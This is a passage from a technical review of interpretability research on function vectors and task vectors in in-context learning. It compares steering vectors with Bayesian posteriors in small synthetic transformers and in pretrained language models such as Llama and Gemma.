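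Decoding a vector into words can mislead, because a vector that decodes to "Python" may simply promote the word "Python". When Yang and colleagues activated the Python heads moderately during a JavaScript task, the model switched to Python code 90% of the time. With stronger activation, it just repeated "Python Python". The switch to working code suggests that the vector does more than promote a word, but the repetition shows that it also promotes the word itself.

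### Taking a vector apart

If one vector mixes a relation with a language or a format, researchers may be able to separate them. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders for this, mainly on Gemma-1 2B. They first averaged the residual stream at the arrow tokens of many prompts for one task. Passing the resulting vector through an autoencoder gave more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and reduced the vector's effect.

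They therefore optimised the feature weights $\theta$ so that the reconstructed vector $v_\theta$ would still make the model do the task:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(v_\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1$$

The first term is the model's loss on the correct answers when $v_\theta$ steers it on bare queries. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Across several models, this removed 50 to 80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

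Some of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, the one for antonyms becomes active on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym appears. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of these features' activity falls on the arrows. Most of them improved performance on only one task when used for steering. The translation tasks were an exception because they share a general translation feature and need another feature to specify the language.

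The antonym feature is active in phrases like "hot and cold", which is consistent with Todd and colleagues' vectors working in ordinary sentences. The translation features suggest that a vector can be the sum of a relation and a language, which would explain why the French antonym vector produced French antonyms. However, the optimisation selects whatever features reduce the loss, so it can keep an effective feature that the model does not normally use.

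Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features, which activate earlier in the prompt, where a demonstration completes the task. These features are not components of the vector at the arrow. Disabling them also disabled the execution features, so the model seems to use them to activate the right procedure. Opiełka and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which concept vectors detect the relation and function vectors execute it, but they consider it equally possible that concept vectors are an unused backup. If the division is real, the function vector is more like a trigger for execution, and the latent task might be easier to find in the signals that activate that vector.

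### Whether format belongs to the task

A defender of function vectors could reply that format is part of the latent task, because predicting the next token depends on the language and layout as well as the relation. The hidden variable would then be a pair $z = (r, \phi)$, where $r$ is the relation and $\phi$ the format, and a vector that gives French antonyms after French demonstrations would encode $z$ correctly. Opiełka and colleagues themselves propose that a function vector depends on both relation and format.

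This is plausible, but without some limit no result could count against the vector, because any change in it could be explained as a change in the task. The model's behaviour can provide that limit. Suppose a prompt contains one English pair that fits several relations, and an experimenter adds two French antonym pairs. If the model has one antonym variable for both languages, the French pairs should make it more likely to answer the next English query with an antonym. If it treats French and English antonyms as unrelated tasks, the French pairs should not help. When evidence does transfer between formats, something inside the model must carry the relation across, so a vector whose versions in the two formats share nothing that represents the relation is not the latent task.

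### Invariance in part of the space

Near-orthogonal vectors can still have a common part. Opiełka and colleagues argue against this for function vectors, on the grounds that a linear subspace for the abstract concept should show up in the cosine similarity. It would, but only if the common part were large. Write each vector as $v = f_\phi + r$, a format part plus a relation part, and suppose that all the different parts are at right angles to each other. Two vectors from the same format but with different relations then have the similarity

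$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{\|f_\phi\|^2}{\|f_\phi\|^2 + \|r\|^2}$$

if the relation parts have equal lengths. If this is 0.90, roughly the average that Opiełka and colleagues found within a format, the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Two vectors with the same relation in different formats would then have a similarity of just 0.10, even though their relation parts are identical. The observed pattern is therefore what one would expect from vectors with a large format part and a small, perfectly invariant relation part.

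One simple check is to subtract each format's average vector from the vectors in that format and compare the remainders. If the remainders for antonyms in multiple-choice prompts and in word pairs point the same way, the part of the vector that represents the relation is the same in both formats. An intervention would be more convincing. One could subtract the antonym vector from the synonym vector, using word pairs alone, then add the difference to the antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts and see whether the model now chooses the letter of the synonym.

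The two formats might instead encode the relation in different directions, related by a linear map, $v_{\text{MC}} \approx A v_{\text{pairs}} + b$. Finding such a map proves little with only seven concepts, because in a space with thousands of dimensions there is always a linear map that takes seven linearly independent vectors exactly to any other seven. A fair test would fit the map on many tasks and use it to predict the vectors for held-out tasks. Two models can use different codes because each has its own later layers to decode them, but within a single model the same later layers have to decode both. Those layers would need to process the vectors differently depending on the format, and the experimenter would have to find out where they do so.

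### Different vectors with the same effect

Two vectors can also look different because they differ in directions that the later layers ignore, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering vectors implies. Two findings give this explanation some support. Patching in outputs from multiple-choice prompts helps the model answer with antonyms in the other formats, and adding one vector twice can work as well as adding a demonstration vector and an instruction vector.

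The "salty" example suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The three function vectors made the model favour "sweet", French antonyms and an opening bracket respectively, so the differences between them clearly affect the output. They might still have the same effect on which relation the model applies. To test this, an experimenter could scale the vectors to equal strength and compare the probabilities of antonyms with those of synonyms and other related words, counting English and French answers together. The test would need many prompts, because the directions the model ignores can differ from prompt to prompt. If the vectors always shifted the odds between relations by the same amount, they would be equivalent as codes for the relation, even though they point in different directions.

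## Testing the vector against a known posterior in small transformers

The posterior-tracking test is strictest when the experimenter can compare the vector with the exact posterior. Nobody can calculate that posterior for a pretrained language model, because the tasks it treats as possible and their prior probabilities are unknown. When training a small transformer on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the tasks, sets their prior probabilities and generates every training sequence, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior after each token.

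Yan and colleagues trained transformers from scratch in three such settings. In the first, each task is a biased six-sided die, and a sequence is 128 rolls of one die. In the second, each task is six regression weights $w$, and a sequence alternates random inputs $x_t$ with noisy answers $w^\top x_t + \varepsilon_t$. In the third, each task is a Markov chain over six tokens, where the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one, so a table of 36 transition probabilities defines the task. The dice and Markov models have six layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers, and the regression model has 16 layers. The main tests use three randomly drawn tasks with equal priors.

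Ordinary ICL prompts are divided into demonstrations and a query, but in these sequences of dice rolls or Markov tokens, every token is both something to predict and new evidence about the task.

### Three dice and four rolls

Suppose that die A is fair, die B gives a six half the time, and die C gives a one half the time. On B and C, each of the other five faces has probability 0.1 (these dice are invented). With equal priors, the posterior after $t$ rolls is

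$$\alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\prod_a p_{k,a}^{\,n_a(t)}}{\sum_{k'} \prod_a p_{k',a}^{\,n_a(t)}}$$

where $p_{k,a}$ is the probability of face $a$ on die $k$ and $n_a(t)$ counts how often that face has come up. Only the counts matter, so the order of the rolls makes no difference. A six multiplies the odds of B against A by three, and any other face multiplies them by 0.6.

| Rolls so far | A (fair) | B (favours six) | C (favours one) | Probability of a six next |
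|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.256 |
| 6 | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.130 | 0.375 |
| 6, 3 | 0.316 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.349 |
| 6, 3, 6 | 0.151 | 0.816 | 0.033 | 0.437 |
| 6, 3, 6, 6 | 0.058 | 0.935 | 0.007 | 0.478 |

If the model's state encodes the posterior, it should move towards B after the first six, move partly back after the three, and then approach B again. If it encodes only the most likely task, it should jump to B after the first roll and stay there.

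### Task vectors and four properties

In symbols, Yan and colleagues' task vectors are centred class means:

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t\big)$$

As before, $h_t$ is the state at position $t$ in a chosen layer and $\mu_t$ is its overall average. Each task's average is computed over 1,024 sequences at late positions, where the posterior is almost certain. The three vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane and form the corners of a triangle around the origin.

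They then state four properties, P0 to P3, that the states of a trained model may or may not have. Long-context stability (P0) means that, late in a sequence, the state depends only on the task and the current token. If $\mu_{t,k,a}$ is the average state at position $t$ for task $k$ and current token $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_t - \mu_{t,z,s_t}\|^2 \to 0$$

where $z$ is the true task and $s_t$ the current token. Long-context decoupling (P1) adds that the task and the token make separate contributions, so that $h_t$ approaches $\mu_t + \theta_z + \nu_{s_t}$. The contribution of die B is then the same whether the last roll was a three or a six.

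Finite-context interpolation (P2) concerns short sequences, where the task is still uncertain. It requires the task part of the state to be the weighted mixture $\sum_k \beta_{t,k}\theta_k$ introduced earlier, which always lies inside the triangle. Bayesian posterior alignment (P3) requires those weights to equal the posterior probabilities:

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \mathbb{P}(z = k \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

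After a single six, the task part of the state should therefore be $0.217\,\theta_A + 0.652\,\theta_B + 0.130\,\theta_C$. Training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't directly require the state to take this form.

Yan and colleagues' proof that two further transformer blocks could turn such a state into the Bayesian prediction works like a lookup table. The first block has one hidden unit for each pair of task $i$ and token $j$, which makes 18 units for three dice with six faces. Each unit computes

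$$\max\big(0,\; \alpha_{t,i} + \mathbf{1}\{s_t = j\} - 1\big)$$

which equals the posterior weight of task $i$ if $j$ is the current token and zero otherwise. Each unit adds its task's next-token probabilities in proportion to that weight. The second block takes logarithms, so that the final softmax returns the averaged probabilities. The construction needs the task and token vectors to be linearly independent, so the residual stream must have at least as many dimensions as there are tasks and tokens together. Three tasks and six tokens fit easily into 128 dimensions. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so this proof doesn't apply to it without changes.

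### How closely the states follow the posterior

P0 holds well. At the end of a sequence, the task and current token explain all but 0.4 to 2.5% of the variance in the dice model's states, depending on the layer. The unexplained share is 0.5 to 7.1% for the Markov model and 4.0 to 8.4% for the regression model.

The evidence for P1 depends on the layer. In the dice model, interactions between task and token account for at most 1.3% of the explained variance. In the Markov model, they account for less than 2% in the first three layers and 12.5% in the fourth. They account for 42% and 51% in the last two, so task and token don't make separate contributions near the output of that model.

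For P2, Yan and colleagues fitted mixture weights to each state. The $R^2$ was close to 1 in most layers and positions but fell to 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov model. This $R^2$ is a lenient measure, because the position average and the token vector explain much of the state by themselves. In the fourth layer of the Markov model, the correct task vectors give an $R^2$ of 0.90, while random vectors of the same length give 0.58.

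Comparing the fitted weights with the exact posterior separates the correct vectors from random ones much better. In the same layer, weights on the correct vectors explain 98% of the variance in the posterior on held-out data, while weights on random vectors explain 16%. The task with the largest weight is also the most probable task under the posterior at essentially every position with the correct vectors, and at 72% of positions with random ones. The Hellinger distance between the weights and the posterior, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, averages 0.11 with the correct vectors and 0.61 with random ones.

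Yan and colleagues also got this result without using task labels. They removed the effect of the current token from the states, reduced the states to their main directions of variation, and clustered them. Each cluster contained sequences from a single task, and the cluster averages tracked the posterior as well as the labelled averages did.

A state that encoded only the next-roll probabilities would pass the dice test as easily as one that encoded a belief about the dice. After a single six, the posterior in the table gives a probability of 0.375 that the next roll is a six. A single die whose face probabilities were the averages of those of A, B and C, weighted by the posterior, would give the same prediction. The posterior weights and the next-roll probabilities also determine each other through a linear map, unless the probabilities of one die are a mixture of those of the other two.

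The Markov model provides a better test because the prediction depends on the current token as well as the task. A belief that the second chain has probability 0.8 implies different next-token probabilities after token 1 than after token 4, but the belief stays the same. In the middle layers, the task part of the state is nearly the same for every current token, as expected if it represents a belief rather than a prediction.

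The last layers seem to represent the prediction more than the task. To test this, Yan and colleagues regressed the Markov model's states on the task, the current token and the model's output scores. The variance that only the task label explained was largest in the third and fourth layers, with a partial $R^2$ of about 0.70, and fell to about 0.42 in the last. The partial $R^2$ for the output scores rose from about 0.05 in the first layer to 0.86 in the last. The model seems to compute an estimate of the task first and then convert it into next-token probabilities, so a vector extracted from too late a layer would mostly reflect the prediction.

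The results also suggest that the state is linear in the probabilities rather than in their logarithms. The log-odds of the true die rise by about the same amount with each roll, while its posterior levels off near 1. The fitted weights level off as the posterior does, even when Yan and colleagues allow them to be negative or greater than 1. Liu, Gong and colleagues' theorem supports linearity in the logarithms, but it covers only the representation after the last layer.

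### Steering to a chosen mixture

A state could track the posterior without the later layers using it. To find out whether they do, Yan and colleagues replaced the part of the state that lies in the plane of the task vectors and left everything else unchanged:

$$h'_t = \mu_t + \sum_k \alpha^*_k\,\theta_k + (I - P)(h_t - \mu_t)$$

$P$ projects onto the plane, and the weights $\alpha^*_k$ are a random mixture unrelated to the sequence. If the later layers use the position in the plane as a posterior, the model's predictions should now match those of a Bayesian predictor with posterior $\alpha^*$.

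Steering moved the model's output most of the way to the prediction for the chosen mixture. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression model, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1, which is still substantial because the answers themselves have a typical standard deviation of about 2.5.

This intervention can show whether the vector encodes a full posterior or only the most likely task. When Yan and colleagues steered the Markov model to the most heavily weighted task alone, its divergence from the chosen mixture was 0.092, compared with 0.062 when they steered it to the full mixture. Most of the improvement over the unsteered model comes from getting the main task right, but encoding the other tasks helps too. The difference should matter most for evenly balanced mixtures, where even a perfect prediction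 from the single most likely task was far from the target, while the model steered to the full mixture stayed close.

The regression result seems to conflict with the experiments of Yang, Lin and colleagues, whose eight-layer regression models did ICL well but gave no usable vector. Two differences may explain this. Yan and colleagues' model had only three tasks to learn, whereas Yang, Lin and colleagues used new regression weights in every prompt, so there was no short list of tasks to learn. They also copied a state into a prompt without demonstrations, while Yan and colleagues changed the state at every position of a full sequence.

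Yan and colleagues tested whether the plane's corners have particular meanings or only the plane itself matters. In the Markov model, they assigned the weights to the wrong vectors. If the later layers needed only some signal within the plane, any three vectors that spanned it would steer equally well.

| Vectors that received the chosen weights | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 0.233 |
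| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| All three rotated by 30° within the plane | 0.075 |
| All three rotated by 60° within the plane | 0.112 |
| Two tasks swapped | 0.143 |
| All three tasks assigned wrongly | 0.198 |

Steering gets steadily worse as the vectors move away from the correct corners. Even the worst assignment does slightly better than no steering, probably because any mixed prediction is closer to a typical random mixture than an unsteered model's confident prediction is.

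This resolves part of the identifiability problem. A triangle with its corners relabelled would contain the same information, but the later layers of this model use a particular code in which each corner stands for one training task. The class means recover that code. The test doesn't rule out other vectors that differ only in directions that don't affect the later layers. The experimenter also defined the three tasks, so the result doesn't help decide whether a language model has one antonym task or separate ones for adjectives and verbs.

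### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

A model that has learned only dice A, B and C will do badly with a fourth die that gives a three 80% of the time. Its posterior will settle on the fair die, the least bad of the three, and it will go on giving a three probability 1/6 however many threes appear. Yan and colleagues call inference over the training tasks task retrieval. The alternative is task learning, which estimates the die from the rolls themselves:

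$$\mathbb{P}(s_{t+1} = a \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) = \frac{n_a(t) + 1}{t + 6}$$

After 100 rolls with 80 threes, task learning gives a three a probability of $81/106 \approx 0.76$. Both retrieval and task learning are Bayesian, but retrieval's prior allows only the training dice, while task learning's prior is uniform over all possible dice.

To see which method a transformer learns, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three major tasks and 10% from a pool of minor tasks. They varied the size of the pool and compared the model's predictions with those of the two methods. The Markov model's predictions were much closer to retrieval with four minor tasks, still closer to retrieval with 64, and closer to task learning with 256 or 1,024. More training and more minor tasks both shifted the dice and regression models towards task learning.

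Adding minor tasks also leaves fewer training sequences for each one, and this may be the cause rather than the number of tasks. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share of the data constant, the Markov model still used retrieval with 256 minor tasks. They couldn't do the same with 1,024, because the shares would have added up to more than all the training data. Making the model wider delayed the change but didn't prevent it. A model therefore seems to retrieve tasks that appear often enough in training for it to memorise them, and to learn general statistics when each task appears too rarely.

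A geometric argument explains why task learning needs more room than the triangle provides. Three task vectors span a plane with two dimensions, but the face probabilities of a die can vary in five independent ways. Yan and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a model that handles a continuous family accurately must have states at least a certain distance from the plane:

$$\text{distance} \;\geq\; \frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{\,d_0/k_\star} - 1}$$

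Here $d_0$ is the number of ways the predictions can vary, $k_\star$ is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, $\delta$ is the prediction error, and $L$ limits how sharply the predictions can change with the state. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the model and the task family. The bound is strongest when $d_0$ is much larger than $k_\star$. It doesn't determine the direction in which the states must leave the plane.

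In the trained models, they are almost perpendicular to it. Yan and colleagues confirmed that the two sets of directions have different functions through a double dissociation, a pair of interventions that each damage a different ability and spare the other. They first suppressed the plane of the task vectors. Then they used minor-task sequences to find the other directions whose suppression did the most damage, and suppressed those. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each intervention removed, averaged over the middle layers.

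| Model | Task plane suppressed: major tasks | Task plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: major tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

A value of 100% means the model predicts as badly as if it had learned nothing from the sequence. Higher values are possible because Yan and colleagues subtracted up to 2.5 times the component they wanted to suppress, which pushes the state to the opposite side of the plane. Suppressing random directions had an effect of at most 3.0%.

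The dissociation held for dice and Markov chains in a repeat with new data and layers fixed in advance. The exact percentages are less certain. For regression, the table lists an average effect of 85.4% on new tasks, but the paper's breakdown by layer shows about 130 to 175% for the same layers.

The search considered only directions at right angles to the task vectors, so it can't show that the model's own directions are nearly orthogonal to them. In 128 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Yan and colleagues repeated the search in the Markov model without that restriction and measured what fraction of the resulting directions lay in the task plane. Early in training the fraction was 8 to 14%, well above the 1.6% expected by chance. It fell to about the chance level as the model began to learn new tasks, so training seems to separate these directions from the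 task vectors.

In the dice model, these other directions mainly encode how often each face has come up, especially in the later layers. These counts are enough to compute a posterior over all possible dice. In the late layers of the Markov model, the corresponding directions encode how often each token has followed the current one. Those counts cover only one row of the transition table, so they are closer to a prediction than to the whole latent task. In the regression model, the directions encode the predicted answer for the current input rather than the estimated weights. This is expected because the search looked for only two directions, and two numbers can't hold six weights.

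This matters for language models because antonyms and capital cities are common in pretraining text, so a function vector for them presumably reflects retrieval. Even if the vector worked perfectly on such tasks, the model might not represent an invented rule in the same place. Yan and colleagues report a similar separation between familiar and unfamiliar tasks in pretrained models, but they had no exact posterior for comparison.

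The distinction may also explain why the second network in Mittal and colleagues' bottleneck model made poor use of a correct latent variable on unfamiliar data. The lookup table in Yan and colleagues' proof has the same weakness because it has entries only for the training tasks. If a second network learns something similar, giving it a correct description of a new task won't produce correct answers. Direct access to the demonstrations isn't enough either, since the standard transformer did no better on unfamiliar data.

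### Brackets without a compact summary

P0 fails in the fourth setting. Each of the 16,796 latent tasks is a balanced string of 20 brackets ("(()())" is a shorter example). A sequence consists mostly of random digits, but each position has a 25% chance of holding the next bracket of the string instead.

Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on these sequences to nearly the best possible loss and found no compact summary of the context in its states. The latent string and the last three brackets left nearly all the variance unexplained at positions where a bracket had to match a distant one. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84% unexplained, and the entire sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%. The first result is harder to interpret than the other two, because a string and a position in it already determine all the earlier brackets.

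The beginnings "(()" and "()(" both have three brackets, one of them still open. If all balanced strings are equally likely, the same continuations can follow both, with the same probabilities. Optimal prediction therefore requires only the number of brackets so far and the number still open, but the model also stores the order of the earlier brackets. This confirms that a trained network can predict well without using the smallest sufficient summary.

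The result is less clearly evidence against a posterior. Each of these beginnings is compatible with a different set of complete strings, so each gives a different posterior over strings. A model that stores all the brackets so far has enough information to identify that posterior, but it lacks a small set of task vectors whose mixture weights express it.

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure on brackets to memory of unlimited length. When they trained models on Markov chains whose next token depends on the last two or three tokens, the mixture weights tracked the posterior about as well as in the simpler case. The variance decomposition also worked for chains with longer memory, up to ten tokens, once they accounted for the whole window of relevant tokens. But with brackets, the model also has to learn 16,796 latent strings instead of three tasks. An experiment with only a few bracket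 strings would help show how much of the failure is due to their number.

### Tasks that vary continuously

In the dice experiments, each corner of the triangle is a separate task. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, study regression tasks that vary continuously and so have no corners. Each task has weights $w = U\beta$, where the columns of $U$ span a small concept subspace and $\beta$ gives the task's coordinates in it. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior after demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is

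$$\beta \mid \mathcal{D} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} Z^\top Z\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma\, Z^\top y$$

The rows of $Z$ are the demonstration inputs expressed in concept coordinates, and $y$ contains their answers. The best prediction for a query $x$ is $\mu^\top U^\top x$.

This prediction uses the posterior mean $\mu$ but not the uncertainty $\Sigma$. If the model only has to output its best guess, a vector that encodes $\mu$ gives the same answers as one that encodes the whole posterior, so an experimenter can't tell from the answers alone whether the vector encodes a belief or a single estimated task. Telling them apart requires a setting like the dice or Markov chains, where the experimenter can intervene on a mixture of distinct tasks, or a model that also outputs its uncertainty.

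The identifiability result is also weaker here. Tang and colleagues prove that data from enough different tasks determine the subspace but not the axes within it, because rotating the axes and adjusting $\beta$ to match leaves every prediction unchanged. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the training tasks determine three specific points in the plane, so a wrong assignment does measurably worse than the right one. If the tasks in a language model vary continuously, experiments should recover the space that contains them but no preferred set of task vectors.

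Tang and colleagues tested for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using prompts whose demonstrations share a factual relation. They corrupted the prompts so that the demonstrations no longer shared a relation, then restored part of the residual stream from the intact run. Restoring a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring the remaining dimensions recovered none. Inserting the component for another relation also moved the answers towards that relation. This is good evidence that a small part of the residual stream carries usable task information, but not that it carries a posterior, because clear demonstrations leave little uncertainty to encode.

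### Beliefs that form over several layers

Yan and colleagues compare the posterior with one layer at a time. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask what a model gains by inferring the task over several layers. In their theory, each layer collects a few statistics from the demonstrations and adds them to a running summary:

$$\Phi_{\ell+1} = \Phi_\ell \oplus \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_{\ell+1}(x_i, y_i, \Phi_\ell)$$

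The sign $\oplus$ means the model appends the new numbers to the old ones, and $\lambda_{\ell+1}$ is what the next layer measures in each of the $N$ demonstrations. What the layer measures can depend on $\Phi_\ell$, which contains the results so far. Raj and Reddy call the summary a function vector. The final layers can calculate a posterior from this vector, although it isn't one itself.

Depth helps only if early results change which measurements are most useful next. For regression weights with a Gaussian prior, they don't, because the remaining uncertainty depends on which directions have been measured and not on the values found. All the measurements can therefore be fixed in advance, and a single layer does as well as several layers that collect the same total number of statistics.

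The opposite holds when the tasks form a tree. A binary tree with three levels has seven branching points and eight possible tasks, one at the end of each path. Each branching point has its own coordinate, and a task involves only the three coordinates on its path. A model with three layers can measure the first branch, then the relevant second branch, then the relevant third. A single layer with three measurements can't use the result of one to choose the next, so its estimate is worse on average. Raj and Reddy report that trained linear-attention transformers match these predictions, and that changing the intermediate summary changes which information the later layers collect.

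Their architecture makes such a vector unavoidable, because the query can reach the demonstrations only through the summary. In an ordinary language model, the query can attend to the demonstrations in every layer. Their theory therefore doesn't establish that language models form a function vector, but it suggests how one might develop if they do. An early layer might determine whether the task is translation or a relation between English words, and a later one whether the relation is antonymy or synonymy. A vector copied from the early layer into a bare prompt would then specify only the broad kind of task, and the later layers would have no demonstrations to infer the specific relation from.

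## Testing the vector against fitted beliefs in pretrained language models

Researchers have to estimate the posterior in a pretrained language model. They can assume that the model's answers express a belief updated by Bayes' rule, and fit the unknown quantities, such as the prior, to those answers. They can also fit mixture weights to the model's activations, as in the small transformers. A good fit to the answers shows that the model behaves as if it had such a belief, but not where the belief is stored. The mixture weights come from inside the model, but treating them as probabilities is an assumption that has to be tested separately.

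### Prior plus evidence

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a belief to answers. They consider a concept $c$, such as a persona the model might adopt, and its complement $c'$, which covers all other behaviour. Dividing Bayes' rule for $c$ by Bayes' rule for $c'$ gives the same sum of prior log-odds and evidence as in the antonym example, now for any prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

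The sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns the total back into a probability.

In the persona experiments, each demonstration consists of the question "Is the following statement something you would say?", a statement, and the yes or no answer the persona would give. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. After $N$ demonstrations, the log-likelihood of $c$ is unchanged and that of $c'$ has fallen by an amount proportional to $N$, so the evidence should grow linearly with $N$.

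Real models learn more slowly. Earlier studies found that a model's loss on the $n$-th demonstration falls towards its floor roughly as $A/n^\alpha$. Bigelow and colleagues therefore add up this loss over the first $N$ demonstrations and use the total as the evidence:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations. The power law comes from observed learning curves, not Bayes' rule, but Bayes' rule can also explain slow growth. Suppose that $c$ always predicts the persona's answer, while $c'$ predicts it at an unknown rate, with all rates between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of $N$ matching answers under $c'$ is then $1/(N+1)$, so the evidence for $c$ is $\ln(N+1)$, which also grows ever more slowly.

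### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues build a steering vector by averaging the activations at the last token of questions with persona-matching answers, then subtracting the average for questions with the opposite answers. These prompts contain no demonstrations, so the vector is neither a function vector nor an activation task vector.

They assume that the model encodes concepts in nearly perpendicular directions and that a linear classifier can read the log-odds of $c$ from a state $v$ as $w^\top v + b_0$. Adding $m$ times the concept's direction $d$ gives

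$$w^\top(v + m d) + b_0 = (w^\top v + b_0) + m\,w^\top d$$

The last term is the same for every prompt. A prior also contributes the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, which is why they treat steering as a change of prior. The equation they fit is

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the prior log-odds and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. Fine-tuning could be another way to change $b$.

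When evidence grows more slowly than linearly with the number of demonstrations, shifting the prior with a steering vector differs from adding demonstrations. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, sixteen extra demonstrations add 4 to the log-odds at the start of a prompt but only 0.94 after 64 others, whereas a steering vector that adds 4 at the start still adds 4 after 64 demonstrations. If evidence grew linearly, the vector would be equivalent to a fixed number of extra demonstrations, and calling its effect a change in the prior would add little.

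The equation also predicts how many demonstrations bring the probability of the persona to one half:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The table uses the same invented values, with $a = 1$ and $b = -4$.

| Steering $m$ | $N^*$ | Probability after 4 demonstrations | Probability after 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
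| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism, with 1,000 questions each. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would have no effect on average. For each persona, they tested every combination of 25 demonstration counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths, averaging the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts per combination. They then fitted four parameters, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, to each persona's 725 averages.

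They then left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing averages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual averages was 0.98 across the five personas. It was 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. For traits that the model already tends to display, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

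Another experiment used a task closer to ordinary ICL. The model classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations used the labels in a rotated order. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations under the rotated and the normal labelling. The model needed many more demonstrations than for the personas, but the equation still predicted the probability of the rotated label with a correlation of 0.96. A vector that favoured a single label could not have produced this result, because the correct label depends on the sentence.

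The correlations are impressive for a model with four parameters, but the test is not very demanding. The held-out steering strengths lie between or next to those used for fitting, and the fitting data already include every number of demonstrations. Many of the averages also lie on a plateau near 1, which almost any S-shaped curve would match. The halfway point $N^*$ is harder to predict, and its correlations were 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

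The equation also holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. It implies that very strong steering should make the persona's answer almost certain, but the probability of that answer drifts towards 50%, even after many demonstrations. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

A more serious limitation for the question of the latent task is that the equation describes averages. Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits averages better than individual responses, and compare this with groups of people who behave optimally only in aggregate. If the model switched abruptly to the persona on every prompt, but after 5 demonstrations on one and 30 on another, the average over 100 prompts would still rise smoothly. The smooth curves therefore can't distinguish a vector that encodes graded belief from one that encodes a single task and jumps. Telling them apart would require the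 distribution of answer probabilities across individual prompts near $N^*$, which should cluster around one half if belief is graded and near 0 and 1 if it jumps.

### Reading weights from activations

Yan and colleagues applied the mixture method from their dice and Markov experiments to pretrained models. They began with 12 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and the 12 word tasks that Todd and colleagues had used, such as antonyms and translation into French. They computed each task vector by averaging the model's state just after the query across prompts with 20 demonstrations.

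In each model's best layer, the 12 task vectors explained 51 to 70% of the variation between states on new prompts for the same tasks. That layer was 41 to 71% of the way through. For unnatural tasks, such as repeating a word or spelling the answer backwards, the vectors explained at most 12% in 11 of the models. In Gemma-3-4B they explained 41%, but they also explained 38% for ordinary prose with no task, so they can't separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones in that model.

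Yan and colleagues then fitted mixture weights over five of the tasks and checked whether the correct task had the largest weight. It did in 18 to 32% of cases after one demonstration, when guessing would give 20%, and in at least 97% after four.

The first figure is odd for a posterior, because a single English word with its French translation is already strong evidence against the other four tasks (antonyms, past tenses, plurals and the countries of landmarks). Either the models make little use of that evidence or the projection doesn't capture their use of it. Comparing the weights with the models' answers after one demonstration would help tell which.

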